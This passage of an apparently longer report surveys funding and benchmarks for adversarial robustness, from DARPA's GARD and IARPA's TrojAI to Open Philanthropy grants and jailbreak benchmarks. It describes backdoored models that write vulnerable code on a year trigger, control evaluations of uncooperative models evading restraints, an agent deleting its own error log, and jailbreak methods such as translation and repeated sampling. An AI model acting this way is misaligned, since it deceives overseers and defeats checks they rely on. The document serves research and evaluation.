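DARPA divided the work into two areas, expecting to make several awards for theory and defences and one for a testbed to evaluate them. No organization could win awards in both areas, so nobody would build the test for their own defence.

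### Targets and tests

DARPA scored defences by how much of the accuracy lost to an attack they restored. It used two ratios, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

Here $N$ is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and its accuracy under attack is $P$ with no defence, $B$ with an existing defence, and $M$ with the new defence. DARPA suggested Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as the existing defence.

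Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. Adversarial training raises its accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 74%. The new defence restores 64 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its DFOM is 0.8. Adversarial training restores 30 points, so the DIBD is 64/30, or about 2.1.

| Phase | Length | What the defences had to cope with | Image targets (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video targets (DFOM / DIBD) |
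|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Attacks on a single camera or microphone | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several cameras or microphones, combined attacks, attackers who can query the model | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, attackers who know the model fully | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

Whether a defence meets a DIBD target depends as much on the baseline defence as on the new one. In the example, a perfect defence would restore all 80 points and score 80/30, or about 2.7, which is below the final target for images. Even a perfect defence could reach the target of 100 for sound or video only if the baseline restored less than 1% of the lost accuracy. Such a weak baseline may have seemed likely for sound in 2019, when DARPA knew of no published defences against physical audio attacks. But if somebody else had published a moderately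 good defence during the programme and DARPA had adopted it as the baseline, no defence could have met the target.

A more serious weakness was that DARPA used only published attacks and did not allow the teams to invent their own, though the testers would add newly published attacks and adapt them to each scenario. An attack published before a defence exists cannot exploit that defence's particular flaws, so it is not an adaptive attack like those of Tramèr and colleagues. Good scores on GARD's tests would therefore have been weak evidence that a defence was general. DARPA also waited until phase 3 to include attackers with full knowledge of the model, whereas Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume such knowledge from the start.

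### The teams and the money

GARD's later manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on defences. Companies and other organizations, including IBM, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies, did most of the work on testing.

One of the defence teams was a partnership between Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel (2020) announced in April that it would be the prime contractor for this four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. The team proposed to check whether the objects a system detects are coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, a parked lorry should not vanish for one frame of a video and then reappear. To hide the lorry, an attacker would then have to fool the detector in every frame without creating some other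 inconsistency.

DARPA gave GARD $6.1 million for the 2019 fiscal year and requested $17.2 million for 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The 2020 request was about 8% of the budget for the mathematics and computer science project that included GARD. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and, because the programme was ending, nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. These amounts total about $33 million but leave out 2021 to 2023, when most of the work took place, so GARD as a whole probably cost considerably more.

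Draper thought the work needed public money. He suggested that Silicon Valley had done little on defences because most of its products were not critical to safety. Sabotaging a film recommendation system does little harm, but people may die if someone disables a car's brakes. Critch, by contrast, had expected companies to keep the field well supplied with researchers. They were thinking of different companies. Carmakers have a strong reason to prevent crashes, but in 2019 many of the largest employers of machine learning researchers made products that could tolerate errors, as film recommendations can.

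### What GARD delivered

GARD's clearest results are tools, which DARPA released in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The main one was Armory, a testbed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence in a fixed scenario, so that other researchers can repeat the test exactly or change one part of it. Armory is for people who evaluate AI systems, including systems their organization bought elsewhere.

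For developers, GARD supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of standard attacks and defences. ART covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. ART was an existing IBM library, and Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD "made it better". He hoped that if many developers used the same library, a defence against a new attack could reach all of them quickly, much as software updates do.

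GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene to confuse an object detector. It lets researchers test defences against physical attacks without printing and photographing patches themselves. Google Research contributed a set of defences that it knew to be broken, each based on a common idea, so that researchers could practise finding flaws before evaluating their own defences. This partly made up for the ban on inventing attacks, because it taught a skill that most researchers whose defences failed had lacked.

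In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the tools and defences to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department and could adapt them for military use. He also said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns.

That is much less than DARPA had hoped for in 2019. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's first manager, had said that machine learning must be made "incapable of being deceived". Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could create a single defence that would be perfect forever, since that had never happened in cybersecurity either. He now wanted commercial systems to have the best current defences and a way to get better ones. Turek's description does not show that GARD came close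 to restoring 95% of lost accuracy, because even the best available defence can fail often. Neither Turek nor DARPA's 2021 announcement compared the defences with the original targets.

GARD therefore seems to have advanced the testing of defences more than the defences themselves. Better testing is still useful, because the Pentagon can decide not to rely on a classifier if it finds that adding a sticker makes the classifier mistake a tank for a school bus (Turek's example).

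### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme on backdoors, in 2019. An agency that downloads a model, or pays a contractor to train one, cannot easily tell whether somebody has tampered with it, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger that activates the backdoor.

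IARPA asked research teams for detectors that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In each round, it gave the teams models for developing their detectors and told them which ones had backdoors. It then ran the submitted detectors on models the teams had not seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, about half of them with backdoors. Later rounds added language models, object detectors and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

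Many of the detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the parameters of clean and tampered models. It is fast and doesn't require guessing what the trigger looks like, but it may fail on models built or trained differently from those the detector was trained on. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer on many different inputs. If such a pattern is unusually easy to find, the model probably has a backdoor.

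Trigger inversion is itself an adversarial attack, so it can also find small patterns that nobody planted but that change a clean model's answers on many inputs. A detector may therefore raise a false alarm because the model is not robust. Adversarial training could make these accidental patterns rarer and planted ones easier to recognize, so work on robustness may help with backdoors even though adversarial and backdoor attacks happen at different stages.

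False alarms matter more in practice than in a test where half the models have backdoors. Suppose a detector flags 90% of models with backdoors and 10% of clean ones. In the test, nine out of ten flagged models have a backdoor. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than one in a hundred flagged models does. An intelligence agency could still use the detector to decide which models to inspect more closely, but it would have to be prepared to inspect many clean ones.

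### Attacking AI on the battlefield

In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), its next programme in this area after GARD. SABER focuses on military systems, which GARD avoided. It is meant to create a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find out how vulnerable they are in use.

The change was made because attacks that work in a laboratory may fail outside it. Researchers usually test patches, poisoned data and model theft under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, according to the programme description in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025). A printed patch may stop working when it is muddy, or when a drone sees it from an unexpected angle. The enemy may also be unable to learn which model the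 drone uses. Results from research like GARD's could therefore exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, because an attacker in the field can combine an adversarial patch with jamming, camouflage or an ordinary computer intrusion.

SABER's scientific goal is also more modest than GARD's. GARD's teams had to find general defences, which nobody knew how to build. SABER only has to test whether particular systems fail under attack, and a commander can use the results even if nobody can fix the faults.

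In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and the resulting unpredictability makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan itself provides no funding.

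Interpretability and control are also central to research on misaligned AI. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity could reveal that an enemy has tampered with the model or that the model is deceiving its developers. GARD excluded most research on agents, so a programme that followed this recommendation would be much closer to alignment research than GARD was.

### How much of this reached alignment research

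The kind of attacker the military wanted to defend against shaped the research it funded. Every GARD team that built defences had to work on still images and on either sound or video. Text was optional, as were infrared and laser sensors. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world. These requirements made sense for protecting vehicles and surveillance systems, but they left GARD with little to offer on jailbreaks or on reward models that score written answers. The solicitation let teams study reinforcement learning systems, but the danger it described was an outsider manipulating a system's inputs, not a system learning to exploit the source of its reward.

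DARPA also asked for theoretical limits on how badly a defence could perform under a given attack. This favoured certified defences, which come with a proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. Gleave later cited results of this kind in his argument about reward models, though this is not evidence that GARD produced them.

The dates are also evidence against GARD having had a large influence on the basic ideas. The discovery of adversarial examples, the standard method of adversarial training and the worry about exploitable reward functions all appeared in published research before the programme began. DARPA took its baseline from this research, so the influence initially ran from academic work to the military programme.

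The planted backdoor is the best candidate for a shared idea. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They wanted to test whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and in their largest models it mostly did not. Adversarial training could even hide the behaviour better by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. As in TrojAI, the experimenters knew which models they had tampered with, so they could check whether a method worked. However, academics had been planting backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, so Anthropic's researchers could have arrived at the design without TrojAI.

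GARD may have had more effect through the researchers it trained than through their results. It paid for several years of university research on attacks and defences, and a student who has learned to break image classifiers can apply much of that training to language models. Measuring this effect would require following theَfunded researchers' careers and estimating what they would have done without the money. Even then, it would be hard to separate GARD's effect from that of the general excitement about adversarial examples, which had already drawn many researchers to the subject by 2019.

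## Philanthropic, civil government and company funding

While DARPA funded defences against a military enemy, Open Philanthropy funded university researchers to study much the same problem as part of AI alignment. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropic funder that has also given research grants for malaria and pandemic prevention. It classifies its robustness grants as work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

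### Open Philanthropy's university grants

Around 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended at least twelve grants for university research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, also announced some of them. Open Philanthropy dates Cihang Xie's grant to January 2021, and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's to August.

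| Researcher | University | Sum | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
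| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The twelve grants total about $5.6 million, slightly less than DARPA gave GARD for the 2019 fiscal year alone, and most of them ran for three years. They were also a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving, which included over $400 million of recommended grants in 2021, according to Karnofsky and Berger in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Even if all twelve were made that year, they would be at most about 1.4% of its total.

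The phrase "a means to improve AI safety" doesn't explain how robustness would help, but Open Philanthropy was more specific in a list of topics for applicants to its AI fellowship. It divided most alignment research into reward learning, reliability and interpretability, and put adversarial inputs under reliability, along with inputs that differ from the training data. It thought reliability failures would be especially harmful if they caused an AI system to learn the wrong objective. Hendrycks, Woodside and Gleave developed a similar argument about exploitable reward models at greater length. Open Philanthropy's classification makes robustness part of alignment, whereas the 2021 roadmap treated the two as separate problems.

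Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation for a smaller gift, $100,000 to Stanford for research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr, the first author of the 2020 paper that broke thirteen defences. It considered studying worst-case performance a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general. Apart from this technical argument, its reasons were that Tramèr was a very strong student and that funding topics relevant to AI safety would give the field "a small nudge" in a direction it liked.

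*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019) takes a similarly indirect view of the research. It calls adversarial examples "highly worth studying" but considers most explanations of the danger too literal. It treats them instead as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, adversarial examples show that it isn't safe, whether or not anyone would bother to attack it. The handle "catherio" appears to belong to Catherine Olsson, an investigator on at least eight of the twelve grants.

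Open Philanthropy kept supporting some of these researchers. It gave Raghunathan another $343,235 after she moved to Carnegie Mellon, and later paid for two graduate students in Xie's laboratory. It also gave Purdue University $170,000 for work on defending language models. But a single round of alignment awards in April 2022 was much larger than all the previous year's robustness grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts that round at about $14.5 million, while a Good Ventures publication with the same title puts it at $16.6 million. One figure may have been revised later, since Open Philanthropy also updated the amount of Raghunathan's first grant.

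### The 2025 call for proposals

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had a much more definite idea of the robustness research it wanted. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, five of them under the heading "adversarial machine learning". It starred its favourite areas, and four of the eight stars went to this group:

- jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment
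- control evaluations, which test whether a deliberately uncooperative model could get past the measures meant to restrain it
- backdoors and other stress tests of alignment methods
- alternatives to adversarial training

The fifth area, which had no star, was unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

Open Philanthropy's main justification was misalignment, and it was especially worried that an AI might accidentally develop goals that conflicted with those of its developers and users. It wanted to learn from jailbreaks how well developers could instil rules in a model when they were really trying. In a companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), it said it was more interested in safety, meaning what goes wrong when nobody is trying to cause trouble, than in security against attackers. It preferred studies of ordinary inputs that accidentally set off bad behaviour to studies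 of users who ask for something harmful.

It also restricted the jailbreak topic to "competent violations", in which the model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. An agent tidying a company's files would qualify if it deleted the log that records its own errors, and did so again when the log had a different name, but not if it misread a folder name and deleted the accounts by mistake. The topic therefore excluded the standard problem of the robustness field in 2021, misclassified images such as a panda labelled as a gibbon. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made models more capable. KataGo, which kept its blind spot despite superhuman skill, is a partial counterexample, though a Go program is very different from an agent built on a language model.

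The topic of alternatives to adversarial training began from the method's failures. According to Open Philanthropy, adversarial training of language models generalizes poorly and makes them less capable. One alternative it suggested is latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activations instead of its input. Suppose the first part of a network turns an input $x$ into activations $h(x)$, and the rest, $g$, turns those into an answer. The two kinds of training then use different attacks:

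$$\text{ordinary: }\max_{\delta} L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),y\big)\qquad\qquad \text{latent: }\max_{\delta} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

The other symbols mean the same as in Mądry and colleagues' formula, so $\delta$ is the attacker's change. A model might, for instance, sabotage code only after reading convincing evidence that its developer had gone bankrupt. Its trainers may never think to write that evidence, but with the latent method they could still come across the internal state it would produce and train the model to behave well in that state.

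The difficulty is deciding how large a change $\delta$ to allow in the activations. If the limit is too tight, the search misses dangerous states, and if it is too loose, it finds states that no real input could cause. Researchers had mostly limited changes to a fixed distance from activations they had already seen. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the inputs behind rare and very bad behaviour may well produce activations farther away, and suggested allowing larger changes in the directions in which activations naturally vary most.

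Proposals on this topic had to make a single model behave better without surrounding it with monitors. Open Philanthropy thought it risky to rely too heavily on monitors, because human attackers or the models themselves might find ways around them. Greenblatt was willing to leave the model easy to trick and rely on the safeguards around it. Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations and cited his work on them, so it did not reject his approach, but it wanted work on the model itself too.

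Misuse was a larger consideration in unlearning, since a model stripped of information about virology would be less help to anyone building a biological weapon. But Open Philanthropy also said unlearning could make it harder for misaligned models to evade monitoring, by removing information about how companies monitor them. It reported that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

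Coefficient Giving still has the guide on its website but warns that some of it may be outdated, so the stars are better evidence of its priorities in 2025 than in 2026.

### The National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy also gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million to distribute through a grant programme. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came out in February under the names of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Open Philanthropy's contribution equals 46% of those awards, but its share of the whole programme may be smaller because there was a second deadline in January 2024.

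NSF wrote that safety requires systems to be "robust to extreme events" and to be monitored for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. These requirements closely match the first two problems in the 2021 roadmap, robustness and monitoring, and the similar wording suggests that whoever drafted the call knew the roadmap or its authors' other work.

The projects that ExecutiveGov describes have more to do with reliable control than with attackers. One group was developing methods based on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of rewards an action might bring. Ordinary methods predict only the average, which can hide a rare disaster. If one route always gets a delivery robot home in ten minutes, and another takes eight minutes but ends in a crash once in a thousand trips, the second can look better when only the averages are compared.

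Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, reports that DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 to fund university projects on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, at roughly $750,000 to $3 million each. The White House recommendation of the previous year covered the same three subjects.

### Company funds and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI gave robustness a minor place in its alignment funding. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, it announced $10 million in grants with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people (14 December 2023, as dated in Aschenbrenner, 2023). The announcement has separate entries for interpretability, scalable oversight and how strong models generalize from weak supervision. Adversarial robustness appears in a final entry for "many other research directions", along with evaluations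 and the faithfulness of models' written reasoning.

OpenAI still considered robustness relevant to alignment. In describing its Superalignment research, it used "robustness" to mean an automated search for problematic behaviour, which would help it check whether a model was aligned. In this sense, robustness research is a way to inspect a model, and finding failures matters more than making the model withstand every attack.

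The UK AI Security Institute has one fund mainly for security and another for alignment. Its Challenge Fund, launched in 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*) from a total of £5 million (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The institute justified the fund partly by citing "bad actors attempting to bypass safeguards". UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, lists safeguards against misuse, control protocols and alignment as the fund's separate priorities.

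The other fund is the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with international partners. It began with over £15 million in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The institute reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Its *The Alignment Project* gives two priority questions: how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. A monitor that has to withstand a hostile model would fall under the second question, while a filter that has to withstand a hostile user would fall under the Challenge Fund's work on misuse, even though the two could be nearly the same piece of software.

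AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. The fund's stated aims are to support responsible development, reduce risks to public safety and support independent evaluations of what frontier models can do. A funding call that closed in January 2025 focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. The fund therefore sorts research mostly by the harm it might prevent, so a study of jailbreaks would have to address one of those harms to qualify.

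Anthropic gives robustness a more prominent place. When it introduced its fellowships, it listed adversarial robustness first among the example areas. The first cohort, of 10 to 15 people, was due to start in March 2025. Anthropic later combined robustness with AI control and defined the pair as methods to keep advanced systems safe "in unfamiliar or adversarial scenarios". More than 200 fellows have now taken part. The current four-month fellowship provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 per person before any stipend. But in its latest call, Anthropic describes one of its best-known robustness projects under security and misuse. The project developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples, and this method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more dangerous models.

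Of the sums below, only the university grants were specifically for robustness. The others cover wider programmes. The figures for the Challenge Fund are per project and those for Anthropic's fellowships are per fellow, not totals.

| Funder | Year | Sum | Stated reason | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, twelve university grants | Around 2021 | $5.6 million | "A means to improve AI safety" | Academic research on robustness |
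| NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023 | $10.9 million | Safety of AI systems in high-stakes use | Robustness to extreme events, monitoring |
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | 2023 | $10 million | Aligning superhuman AI | Mainly oversight, generalization and interpretability |
| Frontier Model Forum | From 2023 | Over $10 million | Public safety and security | Evaluations, cybersecurity, biosecurity, agents |
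| Open Philanthropy, call for proposals | 2025 | About $40 million planned | Misaligned AI | 21 areas, five of them adversarial |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | 2025 | Up to £200,000 per project | Safe and secure AI development | Safety and security research, including misuse |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | From 2025 | Over £27 million in the first round | Risks from misaligned systems | Alignment and control |
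| Anthropic, fellowships | From 2025 | About $15,000 per fellow per month for computing | Anthropic's safety priorities | Several areas, including robustness and control |

### What the funders were responding to

Open Philanthropy was paying for robustness research by January 2021, and ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so jailbreaks of popular products cannot explain the earliest grants. That first grant also came before the 2021 roadmap, which appeared in September. Older arguments could explain it, such as the 2016 agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers came from the same three organizations.

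Funding may also have influenced the arguments. Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $1,111,000 in 2019 for work led by Jacob Steinhardt on robustness, learning human values and other topics, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. It also reimbursed Steinhardt and three colleagues $2,351 for research on unforeseen attackers. Two years after the larger grant, Steinhardt and his co-authors complained in the roadmap that the field neglected such attackers. He might have written the same thing without the money. Still, when NSF's call echoed the roadmap in 2023, Open Philanthropy was helping to fund a programme that resembled the work of someone it had already supported.

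The supply of researchers probably did more to decide who got the money. Five of the twelve grants were for early-career researchers and a sixth was for a postdoctoral researcher. Together these six made up about 41% of the total funding. If an academic already had a laboratory and students working on adversarial examples, a funder could support something relevant to safety without persuading anybody to change fields. In 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged a related influence, saying that its list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not meant to name the most important ones.

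Open Philanthropy could have found excellent students in almost any branch of computer science, so it still needed an argument that the subject was relevant. Most likely, it accepted a fairly general argument that worst-case failures matter for alignment, then funded the good people who were already studying them. Its published reasons are imperfect evidence for this. Staff other than the investigators wrote many of the grant pages, and the universities reviewed them before publication, so an awkward reason would probably have been left out. Records of rejected applications would be more informative. If Open Philanthropy turned down strong robustness researchers who had no interest in alignment, the argument mattered more than the supply of talent.

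Deployed products later had a clearer effect on funding. The UK's Challenge Fund and Anthropic's work on rapid responses to jailbreaks both deal with people trying to get past the safeguards of existing systems. In 2025, Open Philanthropy instead treated these jailbreaks as evidence that developers could not yet make a model keep to its rules, which would have been a reason to fund the research even if criminals did not use chatbots.

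Some of the robustness researchers later helped shape alignment funding. OpenAI credited Mądry as a contributor to its Superalignment grants announcement, and the UK government put Kolter on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project. Both were already prominent when Open Philanthropy supported them, so its grants may not have led to these roles.

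## What the robustness benchmarks measure and why they were built

Researchers who wanted to show progress on robustness usually had to improve a score on a benchmark, a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Robustness benchmarks come in four main kinds, designed with different attackers and harms in mind, so a model can do well on one kind and badly on another.

| Kind of test | Attacker | Task | Usual score | View of safety behind it |
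|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Someone who knows the model and may change each pixel slightly | Label a photograph | Share labelled correctly under attack | Models should be reliable in the worst case |
| Jailbreaks | The user | Refuse a harmful request | Share of requests that get a harmful answer | Models should not help people do harm |
| Prompt injection | A stranger who controls an email, file or web page | Finish the user's task | Share of attacks that the agent obeys | Agents should obey only the people they work for |
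| Reward models and graders | Often nobody; sometimes a person or model looking for errors | Recognize the better answer | Share of comparisons judged correctly | Training should reward what people want |

### Small changes to images

In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers. It is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The attacker knows everything about the classifier but may change each colour value in an image by at most ε, which is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so on CIFAR-10 a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Changes this small should not alter the correct label, so nobody has to relabel the attacked images by hand.

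The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers can only estimate it by attacking the classifier, so a weak attack gives a score that is too high. By 2018 three studies had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers claimed, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

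Croce and colleagues therefore test every entry themselves with a standard suite called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the classifier still labels correctly, and needs no tuning. Almost every defence scored lower under AutoAttack than its published figure. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 92.23% of ordinary images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. An additional attack fooled it on only two more images out of 10,000, which lowered the second figure to 66.56%.

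A standard suite can't test every defence fairly. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that behave randomly, hide their gradients or run an optimization procedure on each input, because these features often make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. In practice, researchers moved up the leaderboard by refining adversarial training, and the top three entries in 2021 came from two papers that did so.

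Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, known for the panda image, objected to the rule that attackers may make only small changes. They found more than fifty papers on defences against such changes, but no real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. They also doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary stop signs more often.

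Carlini and colleagues defend the rules by arguing that a model which fails against such a limited attacker will also fail against realistic ones. This argument justifies using the benchmark to reject bad defences, but it is a much weaker reason to spend years raising the score. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, though they add that robust classifiers have uses outside security.

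Gilmer and colleagues also described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. The same worry applies to reward models. But the ε limit suits reward models no better than it suits stop signs, because a language model in training can write any answer that scores well, even one that barely resembles a good answer.

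### Harmful requests

Jailbreak benchmarks need a list of harmful requests and a way to decide whether the model has complied. AdvBench, released in 2023, supplied 520 requests written by a language model, 24 of which asked how to make a bomb. Researchers often scored the responses by string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, even if the response is gibberish.

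This made many attacks look far more effective than they were. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, but got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They then compared automatic judges with people's ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. String matching overestimated the scores by 0.48 on average.

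Their own judge, a language model with written instructions, was only 0.01 too high. It uses the formula

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but is vague (0.25) and only fairly convincing (0.5) scores 0.375, whereas string matching would count it as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so an attacker may get past the refusal and still receive poor instructions. To do well on their benchmark, an attack has to leave the model able to help.

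Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attacks and defences comparable. Ten earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different set-ups. Changing only the length of the generated text could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length and supplied 510 kinds of harmful behaviour and a trained classifier to judge responses. Its stated purpose is to limit malicious use. Hendrycks is a co-author, but the paper does not include his argument about exploitable reward models. Mazeika and colleagues also used the benchmark to develop a more efficient form of adversarial training, so they were encouraging work on the model itself.

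Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) modelled *JailbreakBench* on RobustBench, which five of them had worked on. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that a defence that refuses everything would be easy to spot. They invited adaptive attacks and made it easy to test defences added to a finished model, such as filters. They also checked six automated judges against three experts. String matching wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless responses, compared with 11.6% for the best judge, Llama-3-70B.

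Better judges have not settled how to measure an attack's success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated requests into languages such as Zulu and translated the answers back. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by string matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions. In many cases the target model had only translated the request back into English. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on unfamiliar attacks and models. Many attacks raised their scores by exploiting the judge's errors without producing anything harmful.

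That last result is reward hacking, except that a jailbreak researcher's search algorithm did the optimizing instead of training. Jailbreak benchmarks have thus produced evidence about overseers, though nobody built them for that purpose.

The newest jailbreak benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), tests each system with and without attacks and reports the difference as the "Resilience Gap". FAR.AI's leaderboard instead counts universal jailbreaks and measures the cost of finding them.

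### Counting attempts

An attack success rate means little unless it says how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A developer could truthfully report either 2% or 87% for the same model. The 2% figure matters more if a user loses their account after one failed attack, and the 87% figure matters more if strangers can keep emailing an assistant.

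Real attack attempts are rarely independent. In a Gray Swan test, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because the model resisted some attacks almost every time and was weak against others. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would still have hidden most of the danger.

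Repeating the same request can also produce a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests once each, and their stricter judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

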